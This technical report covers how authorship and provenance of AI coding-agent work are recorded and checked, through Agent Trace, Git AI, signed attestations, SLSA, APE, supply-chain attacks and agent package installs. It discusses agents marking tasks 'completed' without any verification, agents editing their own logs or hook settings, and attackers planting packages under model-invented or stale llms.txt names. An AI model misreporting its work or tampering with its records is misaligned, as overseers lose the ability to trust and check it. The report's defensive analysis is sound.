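Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for these records. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, published version 0.1.0 as a request for comments in January 2026, and it was still the current version in November. If Ada's agent wrote lines 21 to 30 of a sales report, a full record might contain the following:

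| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| version | 0.1.0 | Version of the format |
| id | A random identifier | Distinguishes this record from all others |
| timestamp | 09:04 UTC, 1 December 2026 | When the tool made the record |
| vcs: revision | A commit ID | The commit in which the line numbers are correct |
| tool | cursor 2.4.0 | The editor or harness, and its release |
| path | reports/sales.py | The file |
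| conversation: url | A link to session a1b2 | Where to find the prompts and replies |
| contributor | ai, with a model ID | Who or what wrote the lines |
| range | 21 to 30 | The first and last line |
| content_hash | murmur3:9f2e8a1b | A short fingerprint of the text in the range |

The contributor can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". "Mixed" covers AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. The "tool" field can identify the release of the harness, which is valuable for a recall. No field records who approved the code.

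To find out who wrote a line, an engineer runs `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line. The engineer then looks up the record for that commit and file and finds the range that contains the line.

This lookup depends on the commit ID, which the format makes optional. The hook runs before the commit exists, and git can't compute the ID until the commit is complete, so the tool has to add the ID afterwards. If it saves the ID of the latest existing commit instead, the lookup will find no record under the commit that introduced the lines.

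Cursor's draft has smaller problems too. Its formal schema accepts only two-part version numbers, such as 1.0, so its own examples, which use 0.1.0, would fail validation. The records are also unsigned, so anyone who can edit them can change "ai" to "human". The fingerprint, which is meant to help a tool find the lines again after they move, doesn't prevent this because it covers only the text of the code.

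Agents sometimes write a script that generates the code, and the harness may then detect only a shell command. Cursor's draft still attributes the code to the agent, and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs. If Ada types in one of those files while the script is running, the comparison will attribute her lines to the agent too.

### Where to keep the records

Agent Trace leaves storage to each tool. One option is git notes, which let a tool attach text to an existing commit without changing the commit's ID. But git doesn't upload or download notes by default, so a colleague's copy of the repository may contain none. And when git replaces a commit with an edited version, the note stays with the old commit unless the user has configured git to copy it.

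Another option is to put the records in ordinary files in the repository, so that every copy includes them. But a commit's ID depends on the contents of its files, so a file can't contain the ID of the commit it belongs to. The tool has to add the record in a later commit. Two branches that update the same record file may also conflict. A separate database avoids both problems, but the operator has to maintain it for as long as the code is in use.

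Git AI is an open-source extension to git. Agents report their edits to it through hooks, and when a person or agent commits the code, Git AI logs the agents' lines in a git note. A command similar to `git blame` shows which agent wrote each line. The main difference from Agent Trace is that Git AI also handles changes to the history. When git replaces old commits with new ones, the extension works out where the agents' lines went and writes new notes for the new commits.

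Both systems rely on reports from the agents' tools rather than detecting AI-written code by its style. This avoids wrong guesses, but code gets no AI mark if it comes from a tool without a working hook or if someone pastes it from a chat window.

### Ten lines on their way to a release

Suppose Ada's agent writes ten lines, and the harness commits them under her name with an AI co-author trailer. Four things then happen:

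1. Ada replaces three of the lines with her own and commits the change without a trailer.
2. A formatter, a program that standardises the layout of code, indents all ten lines further. Ada commits the result.
3. She rebases her branch, which means that git recreates her three commits on top of her colleagues' latest work.
4. She squash-merges the branch, which combines the three commits into a single new one.

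Seven of the lines are still the agent's, apart from spacing. The table shows how many lines each scheme would attribute to the agent after each step. For the trailer, an engineer uses blame to find the commit that last changed each line, then checks that commit for a trailer. The Agent Trace column assumes a tool that saves the correct commit ID at the start but doesn't update its records afterwards.

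| After this step | Author field | Co-author trailer | Agent Trace | Git AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's commit | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ada's edit | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The formatter | 0 | 0, or 7 if blame ignores spacing | 0, or 7 if blame ignores spacing | 7, if it matches the indented lines to the old ones |
| The rebase | 0 | Same as before | 0 | Same as before |
| The squash merge | 0 | 10 if the new message keeps the trailer, otherwise 0 | 0 | Same as before, if it runs on the merge |

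The author field is wrong throughout because the harness used Ada's name. If Copilot's cloud agent had written the lines under its own account, the field would have been right at first.

Ada's edit causes little trouble for the other three. Blame links her three lines to her own commit and the remaining seven to the agent's. But Agent Trace's fingerprint stops matching because it covers all ten lines together. A tool could save a fingerprint for each line, but those would also stop matching where the indentation changed, unless the tool removed spacing first. Cursor's draft doesn't specify whether tools should remove spacing.

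The formatter causes more damage, since it becomes the last thing to have changed every line. Blame's option to ignore spacing solves the problem here, but it wouldn't help if the formatter had also split long lines or changed the quotation marks. Running the formatter before the agent's first commit is better, because the hook's final record then describes the lines as git stores them. Cursor's draft shows how to list formatters in a record's optional metadata.

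The rebase gives all three commits new IDs but keeps their messages, so the trailer still works. The Agent Trace record, however, contains an old ID that blame no longer returns. Cursor's draft leaves it to each tool's developers to handle rebases. The draft also supports Jujutsu, a newer version control system whose change IDs stay the same through a rebase, so the lookup would still work there. If the agent had signed its commit with its own key, the rebase would also have removed the signature.

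After the squash merge, blame attributes all ten lines to one new commit. If the new message keeps the trailer, everything in the pull request counts as co-authored by the agent, including the three lines that Ada wrote. If she deletes the trailer while tidying the message, the main history no longer shows that the agent was involved. Git AI can keep the correct count of seven, but many teams merge with the button on a hosting site, where Ada's copy of the extension doesn't run. The operator then needs an automated job on the server to write the new log.

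For a recall, attributing ten lines to the agent is much less harmful than attributing none, since someone only has to check three lines unnecessarily. A team that squashes its branches should therefore have the merge job copy every AI trailer into the new commit message, and keep the original commits so that an engineer can still separate Ada's lines from the agent's.

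## Signed attestations that tie an artifact to the agent session behind it

Trailers and Agent Trace records are unsigned, so even if a merge job copies them perfectly, anyone with write access can change them later. A signed attestation is much harder to change without someone noticing. It also doesn't have to be part of a commit, so it can cover a package, a container or a model file as well as code.

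### The in-toto statement

Many software attestations use a format from in-toto, an open-source project. As Kainan and Hershman explain, in-toto began with signed records of each step in a supply chain, which let users check that the expected steps had produced the files they received. The project later defined a general statement that can carry any claim about a file. Here is a possible statement about greeting.txt, the five-letter file from the first section:

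```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "greeting.txt",
      "digest": { "sha256": "2cf24dba…" }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://example.com/agent-session/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "session": "a1b2",
    "model": "example-model-4",
    "owner": "ada@example.com"
  }
}
```

The statement's subject identifies the file by its digest, and the name is only a convenience. If the file's contents change, the statement no longer applies, even if the name stays the same.

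The predicate contains the claims, and the predicate type specifies how software should read them. Anyone can define a new predicate type, so a proposal for agents can reuse existing tools for signing and checking statements. But software that doesn't recognise the type can check only the signature and the digest.

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has supported these statements since 2023. The example in GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) has version 1.2.0 of a package called sigstore as its subject, along with the package's SHA-512 digest. A service account has no bytes to hash, so it can't be a subject in the same way. An operator could instead make a statement about the log of the session that created the account.

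The signature goes in a wrapper called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), which holds the statement, a label for the type of document, and one or more signatures. Each signature covers the label and the exact bytes of the statement. Software can write the same JSON data with different spacing or in a different order, so two programs might disagree about what the signer signed if the signature didn't cover the exact bytes. Signing the label prevents someone from passing off a signed statement as another type of document.

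### Signing with Sigstore

With an ordinary signing key, Ada has to keep a secret file safe for years, possibly on the same laptop as her agent. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces it with a key that lasts for one signature:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the secret one in memory.
2. It gets an identity token from a login provider. For a person, the token contains an email address. For an automated build on GitHub, it identifies the repository and the workflow, which is the file of instructions for the build.
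3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the envelope and discards the secret key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log, which records when they arrived.

Someone who checks the signature a year later will find that the certificate has expired, but the log entry shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The checker also has to confirm that the certificate contains the expected identity, because anyone with an email address can get a valid certificate from Sigstore. A later section covers the Merkle-tree proofs that help detect changes to such a log.

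Sigstore doesn't distinguish Ada from her agent. If the agent can obtain her identity token, the certificate will contain her email address. The operator still needs to give the agent its own identity, as described earlier.

Red Hat uses Sigstore to sign agent cards, the documents agents use to identify themselves to one another, and attaches a record of how each card was built. An operator can then check who built an agent before trusting it. This check doesn't cover the components the agent adds afterwards.

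### What SLSA requires

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of guidelines for protecting software from tampering. The current version, 1.2, announced in November 2025, has two tracks (SLSA, 2025). The Build Track covers how source code becomes a package, and the new Source Track covers how changes get into the source code.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Build 1 | The package comes with provenance that describes its build |
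| Build 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance |
| Build 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach |
| Source 1 | The project uses version control |
| Source 2 | The source platform preserves the history and issues provenance for each revision |
| Source 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's technical controls and provides evidence of them |
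| Source 4 | Two trusted persons review every change to protected branches |

An operator can't tell from either track whether an agent wrote the source. Build provenance starts with a commit and looks the same whether Ada typed the code or never read it. Source provenance shows which accounts were involved and which controls were active, but an agent that uses Ada's login appears as Ada.

Agents can weaken even the highest source level, which requires two-party review. SLSA's *Source* presents this review as protection against one person changing the software alone. If Ada's agent submits a change under her login and the platform counts her as one of the two reviewers, her colleague Ben may be the only person who has read the change.

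The omission follows from one of SLSA's guiding principles, which is to trust code rather than individuals. SLSA provenance therefore traces an artifact back to its source and no further. The working draft of the next version adds tracks for build environments and dependencies, but none for AI authorship. It also includes "verified properties", which let organisations describe controls that don't fit the existing levels. An organisation could perhaps use one to state that a revision has agent evidence, though others couldn't rely on that statement without a shared definition.

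The TODO Group (2026), an association of people who run companies' open-source programmes, says that SBOMs, SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore may not fully capture whether AI generated or modified an artifact, which model or agent took part, what instructions it had, how much human review there was, and who was responsible.

SLSA build provenance ties a package's digest to a commit ID, which is half of the link between the package and an agent session. If a second attestation ties that commit ID to session a1b2, an engineer can trace the package to the commit and then to the session.

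### Agentic Process Evidence

Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing packages. In October 2026 they proposed a record called Agentic Process Evidence (APE), which provides the other half of the link. It works in four stages.

A collector attached to the agent's harness writes one log per session. The log must include a session ID, the harness's name and version, and a timeline of events, such as prompts, tool calls and the agent's replies. The request for a tool call and its result are separate events, and the result can include digests of the files the tool changed. If one session starts another, the new session's log can identify the session that started it.

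Recording the model is optional, although an operator would need that record to withdraw everything a faulty model wrote. When the model is recorded, the log has one field for the model the harness requested and another for the model that ran. These can differ because a provider may map a general model name to a particular release.

**Linking the sessions to a commit.** The commit doesn't exist when the first session starts, so the collector groups sessions under a temporary identifier, such as the branch name. Once someone commits the code, the collector links the group to the commit ID. Kainan and Hershman recommend waiting to make this link until the commit reaches the company's main branch, because developers often rewrite commits before that. Waiting would avoid the failure in the ten-line example, where a rebase left the Agent Trace record with an old commit ID.

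**Signing the statement.** The collector uploads the logs and signs an in-toto statement whose subject is the commit. The paper's example concerns an agent that limits how often customers can place orders. A shortened version looks like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| subject | Commit bf02510… | What the statement is about |
| predicateType | agentic-process/v0.1 | Which fields to expect |
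| processType | code-development | The kind of work |
| providers: harness | cursor 3.5.33 | The harness and its release |
| providers: resolved model | claude-opus-4-8-20260701 | The model that ran |
| sessionsLogs | a1b2c3d4….json, digest 7c3a1f8e…, and two more | Where to find each log, and how to check it |
| tools | Read, Write and a tool that lists routes | What the agent used |
| contextArtifacts | development-guidelines.md, digest 3b1f9c2a… | Standing instructions given to the agent |
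| requirements | FIN-3678 | The task |
| result | COMPLETED | How the work ended |
| owner | ada@myorg.com | Who is accountable |
| reviewers | ada@myorg.com | Who oversaw the work |

The statement contains digests of the logs instead of the full logs, so it stays small. If the company later has to delete a log because it contains personal data, the statement still shows which harness and tools were involved.

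**Checking at the gate.** A gate is an automated check that can stop a change from being merged or deployed. It runs outside the agent and does the following:

1. It gets the commit ID from the repository and fetches the statement for that commit.
2. It checks the signature against a list of authorised signers, and confirms the predicate type and the subject.
3. It fetches every session log and compares its digest with the one in the statement.
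4. It compares the fields with the company's policy. A policy might require an approved model, for example, or a human reviewer.

The gate blocks the change if the statement is missing or any check fails. GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so a missing statement has to make the check fail.

Some policies are too vague to check by comparing fields, such as a rule that the agent must follow the company's architecture guidelines. For these, Kainan and Hershman suggest that a separate program, possibly another language model, read the logs and sign its own statement with a verdict. The signature doesn't make the verdict any more reliable than the program that reached it.

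APE would make recalls much easier. If the company finds a fault in one release of a harness, an engineer can search the logs for that release, find the statements that cite those logs, and list the commits. This requires a search index of the logs, which the company has to build and maintain.

The design works at the level of commits, so it can't separate Ada's lines from the agent's, and Kainan and Hershman list integration with Agent Trace as future work. Their four worked profiles cover code written with a developer, code written autonomously, code review and customer support. None covers an agent that installs a package directly on a server or creates an account, although an operator could probably use the session log as the subject, as the customer support profile does.

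The gate also can't distinguish a commit that a person wrote by hand from one made in an agent session that the collector missed, since neither has a statement. Blocking both would stop people from committing their own code, and allowing both would let unrecorded agent work through. One solution is to require people to sign a different statement for their own work, using a hardware key that they have to touch. Commits with neither statement would then count as unattributed.

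Kainan and Hershman describe the components but don't report running them, and their example records don't come from a real deployment, so there are no figures yet on how many sessions a collector would miss or how often a gate would block legitimate work.

### OpenFab and other proposals

OpenFab, an experimental open-source project, runs the whole workflow itself instead of attaching a collector to someone else's harness. Its developers demonstrated it to a TODO Group working group on 30 June 2026. OpenFab turns a user's plain-language description of a change into a specification with acceptance criteria that software can check. It then writes or modifies the code, runs the checks, and signs an attestation if they pass.

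OpenFab calls the resulting record an AI-BOM, a term that usually means a list of the models and datasets in a product. OpenFab's version also describes how the artifact was made. It uses in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore, so existing tools can check parts of it.

OpenFab has stricter rules for human approval than APE. It doesn't let an agent merge its own work, and an operator can require approval from a set number of people in a group, such as two of five maintainers. APE lets each company decide whether to require reviewers. Neither system's record shows how carefully a reviewer read the code.

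OpenFab's attestations can move with the repository, so someone can check them offline or after the project changes hosting sites. APE keeps its statements and logs in a separate registry, which is easier to keep away from the agent but has to last as long as the code does. Companies already working with several harnesses will probably find APE easier to adopt, because OpenFab requires them to do the work inside it.

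A third proposal, TRACE v0.2, is still a draft and is unrelated to Agent Trace. According to Kainan and Hershman, a TRACE record covers the model's identity, a measurement of the environment it ran in, the policy, the class of data, and a digest of the tool transcript. The record describes one execution but doesn't link it to a commit or release, so an engineer who starts with a faulty package can't use the record to find the session.

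All of these designs depend on records made at the time of the session because, as the TODO Group points out, the same prompt can produce different code on a second run. An independent party can check a reproducible build by compiling the same source and comparing the result with the published package, but can't check an agent's session by rerunning it.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature on an APE statement shows which authorised signer produced the statement, but not that the statement is true. In the paper's sample log, the agent writes a file containing the new order limiter, but the log gives the file's digest as e3b0c442…, the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. The sample data also gives the model a version number that appears to be a date in July 2026, although the session took place in April. These are harmless placeholders, but if a collector signed the same data,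 the signature would be valid, and a gate that checked only signatures, log digests and required fields would accept it.

The signature doesn't show that the statement is complete either, because each way of capturing a session misses something. A hook records only the events that the harness emits, and a proxy, which relays the agent's traffic, records only the calls that pass through it. If Ada's agent uses the shell to start a second harness that has no hook, the log may contain only the command that started it.

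An envelope also can't prevent someone from deleting it. If an attestation disappears before the merge, a gate that requires one will block the change. If it disappears a year later, the remaining attestations will still be valid and won't show that one is missing. A public log helps because it keeps the deleted attestation's entry.

Kainan and Hershman argue that the agent's tools must not be able to reach the log store or the signing key. An agent that can edit its transcript before the collector signs it can remove a command or add a test that never ran, and one that can use the key can sign a record of a session that never happened. Neither requires bad intent, since an agent tidying up temporary files might delete part of its own log.

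The signing service should run on a different machine, or at least under a different system user, and accept events from the harness without letting anyone change earlier ones. The hook is harder to protect because it usually runs on the same laptop as the agent, and the agent may be able to edit the hook's settings. An operator can compare the session log with the kernel's record of the processes that descended from the harness. If the kernel recorded a file write that nothing in the session log explains, the collector missed something.

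### Malicious packages with valid provenance

In 2026, attackers got code running inside a trusted process, where it could reach the means of signing, and published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a widely used family of JavaScript libraries. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which covers the maintainers' postmortem, reports 84 malicious versions published in six minutes. OSV's security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), dates them to between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May. The attack, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages.

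The malicious packages had valid attestations because the attacker's code ran inside TanStack's real release process and used the identity token GitHub had issued to that process. SLSA (2026) reports that the attestations correctly identified the builder, the repository and the workflow, and were indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. According to the advisory, the attacker hadn't changed the publishing workflow.

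According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build Level 2, although several news reports described the packages as having Level 3 attestations. Level 2 prevents some attacks, since an impostor can't produce provenance from a repository they don't control. However, it doesn't require the platform to isolate builds or to keep signing credentials away from them. A platform that met Level 3 would have stopped this attack.

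Other checks vary in how well they would have worked:

- **Checking for the expected builder** would have failed to catch the packages, because the builder was the right one.
- **Checking the source** would probably have failed too. The harmful code entered during the build, so an APE statement about the commit could have been entirely accurate.
- **Checking how the workflow ended** would have worked. Both runs that published malicious packages finished with the status "failure". SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes, but standard tools for checking provenance don't look at this status.
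- **Rebuilding independently** could have worked where the build was reproducible, because a clean build would have produced a different package.

Level 3 matters more when agents can edit build files. According to SLSA, a user of a Level 2 package trusts every developer who can influence the build, because those developers control the build environment. If an agent can change the workflow, the user is trusting that agent too. At Level 3, the user trusts the platform instead. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow that its developers don't write themselves, so whoever controls that workflow has to be trustworthy. An operator should make sure that agents can't edit the shared workflow.

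Another weakness is that an attestation can correctly identify a repository that has a new owner, as a flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing feature shows. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) explains that a maintainer authorises a publisher by entering the name of an organisation or user, a repository, a workflow file and an environment. Names on GitHub can become available again after an owner renames or deletes an account or repository. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm relied on the name and ignored the permanent ID numbers in GitHub's token. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that whoever took over an abandoned name could publish new versions of the packages that still listed it as a trusted publisher, and that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages.

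Such a release would have a valid attestation identifying the new owner's repository. Because that repository had the old name, a user who compared repository names across releases might see no difference. Comparing the permanent IDs would reveal the change.

GitHub was already dealing with a similar problem in April, when it announced that the tokens its workflows present to cloud providers would include permanent IDs in the main identity field, by default for repositories created after 18 June (GitHub, 2026). Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Trusted Publishing settings now expire after 48 hours unless the project uses them, and the first successful release ties them to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub didn't make clear in its statement to Zorz whether this also protects settings that were already in use. Nobody knows whether anyone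 exploited the flaw.

*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked another campaign to a compromised package with valid provenance.

On 3 September, GitHub announced a malware scan for staged packages, which npm holds back before release. A maintainer can approve a staged package only after the scan has finished, according to *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). The same update lets a project authorise several publishing workflows, such as one for stable releases and one for early versions. A user who wants only stable releases therefore has to check which workflow produced the package as well as whether its attestation is valid.

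Missing provenance is also hard to interpret. npm generates it automatically only for public packages from public repositories that use Trusted Publishing, and maintainers can turn it off. Packages built from private repositories get none from npm, so a company that wants to trace them to agent sessions has to produce its own attestations.

### How often "completed" has evidence behind it

If the collector fills in the "result" field of an APE statement from the agent's own report, the signature may protect a claim that nobody has checked. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) of Intel measured how often this happens by analysing 45 of their own coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026, which included 20,577 tool executions.

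The agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code. For 186 of them (57.8%), the log contained no verification, such as a test run, between the edit and the status change. The work may still have been correct, and someone may have tested it later.

Khan and K S also looked at episodes, each of which starts when a person prompts the agent. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes with code edits ended without any independent verification after the last edit. A program classified the episodes, and a blind audit found that 83.3% of its "unverified" labels and 96.7% of its "verified" labels were correct. The estimate corrects for the wrong labels. If the program labels 25.1% of episodes unverified, the corrected share is 0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033, or about 23.4%.

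The 95% confidence interval runs from 17.1% to 35.7%, and earlier versions of the program gave uncorrected rates as high as 42.1%. The study covers 45 sessions from a single source, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. But even the low end of the interval is too high for an operator to treat an agent's "completed" as proof. A gate should require the result of a test that ran after the last edit, ideally on a machine the agent doesn't control.

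In the same study, 40 of the 3,548 file changes that agents requested never succeeded. A collector that logged only the requests would wrongly attribute those 40 changes to the agents, which is a good reason for APE to log results separately.

Timing was a poor way to link sessions. Khan and K S found 24 pairs in which one session reused files from another, with a median gap of 8.8 days. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of the pairs. A collector that has to list every session behind a commit should therefore track the files themselves.

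Complete logs are also risky to keep. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access tokens in 1,326 log records, spread across 16 of the 45 sessions. Of these matches, 208 were almost certainly tokens, though only five tokens were distinct. Their system, Soei, keeps a chain of event records that leaves out prompts, code and command output. Each record's digest also covers the previous record's digest, so changing an old event breaks every later link. The chain took up a fifth of the space of the original logs and contained no credentials.

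Kainan and Hershman instead want a log as complete as the harness can make it, including the prompts and the results of tool calls. An engineer needs the prompts to learn whether Ada named a package or the agent chose it, and Soei's ledger can't show this. A reasonable compromise is to remove credentials before the collector computes the log's digest, restrict who can read the full logs, and keep a record without any content for longer than the full logs. Credentials have to be removed before signing because deleting a password afterwards would change the log's digest and make the gate reject it.

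## Packages, plugins and tool servers that agents install

A signed attestation can show how a publisher built a package, but not why Ada's company has it. To find that out, an engineer needs a record made at the time of the install. Package managers, the tools that download and install packages, leave several records, but none normally shows who chose the package.

### From a name to code on disk

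Suppose Ada asks her agent to tidy the product names in a sales report. The agent decides that a library would help, settles on text-tools, and runs `uv add text-tools`. (uv is a newer alternative to pip.) Four things then happen:

1. uv asks the registry, the site that hosts the packages, which releases exist. It picks 2.1, the newest one that works with the project.
2. It adds text-tools to the manifest, the file that lists the packages a project asks for.
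3. It works out which other packages text-tools needs, and writes the exact version and digest of each one to the lockfile, so that later installs get the same files.
4. It downloads the files, checks their digests and unpacks them.

| Record | What it keeps | What it shows about who chose the package |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | The packages the project asks for, each with a version or a range | Nothing |
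| Lockfile | The exact version, download address and digest of every package, including indirect dependencies | Nothing |
| Registry | The publisher, the upload time, the digests and the number of downloads | Nothing in the public figures |
| Installed files | A list of the files with their digests, the name of the installing tool, and a marker on packages that someone requested directly | "uv", whether Ada or her agent ran it |
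| Package manager's log | The command, the time and any errors | At most, the user account |

There is often no record of who or what installed a package. pip writes no log unless the user asks for one, and npm keeps only its ten most recent logs by default. Debian's system package manager logs which user requested an install, but if an agent works under a person's account, the log records that person instead of the agent.

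The commit that changed the manifest is usually the best lead, because its trailer or attestation may identify the session. But if the agent just runs `pip install text-tools`, pip changes neither the manifest nor the lockfile, so there may be nothing to commit.

The manifest also doesn't show why an agent picked a version, so an engineer who reads it later can't tell whether an old version was chosen deliberately. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks that described a feature without naming a package, and ran each task three times. Among the runs that declared the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 (29%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%). Often the model had written the version from memory. In other runs the agent chose an older release on purpose, for example to support an old version of Java.

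Every run that involved GitHub Actions, GitHub's system of reusable build steps, produced an outdated reference. These references are particularly hard to trace because the agent runs no install command. It adds a line to a workflow file, and GitHub's build machine downloads the code later, so a process log on Ada's laptop would show only that the agent edited a file.

### Names that models invent

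Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models and checked the packages in their answers against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist when the model wrote the answer, which is about the same rate as the best commercial models of 2024. The answers of all five models had 104 nonexistent package names in common.

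An attacker can register a package under a name that a model invented and wait for someone to install it. This seems to be rare so far. Packages appeared under 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and Churilov found a malware record for one of the 25. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware in the past.

These rates probably overstate how often an invented name gets into a project, because the models were answering questions, not working as agents. When an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the command fails and the agent can look for the right name. But if someone has registered the invented name, the install succeeds and every record looks normal.

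Checking that a package exists isn't enough. In tests of small coding models that run on a user's own computer, *Names Can Hurt* (2026) flagged 179 of 823 package names as likely inventions. Half were not on PyPI, the main Python registry. The other half were there but had suspicious metadata, though a few may be legitimate projects.

Operators can also check dates. If a commit from June mentions text-tools, but the package first appeared on the registry in October, somebody registered the name after the model or a person had written it down. Operators can run this comparison across a whole codebase using the registry's upload times and the git history.

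### Names from documentation files

An agent may also copy a package name from a website. Some companies publish a file called llms.txt, which Common Crawl describes as a small, curated map of a site for language models. The file often includes install commands.

In August 2026, researchers tested what happens when those commands are out of date. According to an account quoted in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026), they scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology companies, and found 8,265 of these files. Of those files, 120, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain name that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons, including typos, renamed or abandoned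 packages, and documentation that a model had made up.

The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them. A machine at a Fortune 500 company responded within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed, including some from other Fortune 500 companies and start-ups. Each response included the chain of parent processes that had started the install. These chains showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were among the agents involved.

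Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* identifies the researchers' company as Pandex and reports 237 dead package references across six registries. It puts the number of files at 8,565, which may be a typo, since TechRadar also reports 8,265.

The parent processes are the most useful part of this evidence, because a download alone doesn't show that an agent chose the package. Sophos describes a package that was on PyPI for about an hour and reached 15 systems, one of which was a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to analyse them. Download counts for package names invented by models are also hard to interpret. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, recounts that Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and it was downloaded 30,000 times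 in three months. That total can't be broken down into downloads by people, agents and scanners.

Most llms.txt files have little influence on agents. Ahrefs, a marketing-software company, studied 137,210 domains and found that 97% of the files received no requests, according to Common Crawl. The Pandex researchers looked at large companies, whose documentation agents are more likely to read.

In these installs, it is less clear who selected the package. The vendor's documentation named it, the agent decided to follow the documentation, and the user may have asked only for a working setup. The package is agent-introduced because no one at the operator specifically chose it. A good record also includes the page where the agent found the name, so that the operator can search for every session that relied on the page if it turns out to be wrong.

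### Whether agents check before they install

In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) tested whether agents use the signatures, attestations and SBOMs that some publishers provide. Shan deposited the hypotheses, the choice of projects and the analysis plan before the first trial.

Shan took six open-source research projects and made nine copies of each. One copy had no added provenance material. Four copies each had one kind: an SBOM, a signed release, a build attestation, or a file listing the project's official channels. Two had a signature or an attestation from the wrong identity, one had all four kinds, and one had metadata that contradicted itself. In each trial, Shan asked an agent to install one copy in an isolated container. Shan used two harnesses, one of which asked for approval before each command, and scored the trials from the containers' logs rather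 than the agents' reports.

In 9 of the 1,920 trials (0.5%), the agent opened one of the added files before deciding whether to install. In three of those trials, it installed nothing. No agent ran a command to verify a signature or an attestation, so the agents had no way to notice that some of these came from the wrong identity.

| Model | Trials | Opened a provenance file before deciding |
|---|---|---|
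| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, run locally | 1,200 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (supplement) | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 (supplement) | 72 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (supplement) | 72 | 1 |

The overall rate depends heavily on the mix of models. Most trials used the small local model, which usually finished in two turns and hardly explored the project. Sonnet's rate was 2.5%, still very low.

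The last three rows come from a smaller supplement with more capable models. It used only the copies with no added material and the copies with all four kinds, so in about half of the planned trials the agent had nothing to open. The Fable 5 trials also ended early because of Shan's spending limit. With so few trials, any of these models could have a verification rate of several percent, but there is no sign that paying for a stronger model makes verification more likely. Fable 5 cost about $1.00 per trial, ten times as much as Sonnet.

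The registered test found no significant difference between copies with provenance material and copies without it (p = 0.50). The low rate is a stronger result than this comparison, which is weak evidence because the unmodified copies contained none of the files that counted.

The study has other limits. All nine positive trials came from two of the six projects. The agents installed from a local copy rather than a registry, and the containers had no network access, so an agent couldn't consult a public signing log. A script approved every request, so the study doesn't show what happens when a person refuses one. Shan also used one fixed prompt per harness, and an agent told to verify might behave differently.

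Installs often failed too. Agents ran an install command in 1,779 of the 2,114 trials, including the supplement, and 1,214 of those commands ended in an error, mostly because the container couldn't fetch other packages. A log of install commands therefore needs to include each command's exit status, or the operator will count packages that were never installed.

Shan concludes that the harness should verify packages before every install and log the result. Bagmar and Saraf (*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, July 2026) reported that none of the four harnesses they tested had such an automatic check. They also found that agents noticed misspelled package names much more reliably than untrusted sources. Project files can direct a package manager to an additional registry, so an install record should include the package's source as well as its name.

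### Skills, tool servers, extensions and settings

Agents also install components that never appear in a manifest or lockfile. One example is a skill, a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Pkg Stats' *llmstxt-cli* describes a tool that turns llms.txt files into skills. One command fetches a file from a hub, saves it as a skill, links it to each agent on the machine, and edits the standing instructions in CLAUDE.md. The command runs through npx, which downloads and runs a package without changing the manifest or lockfile. Every later session may still follow the new instructions.

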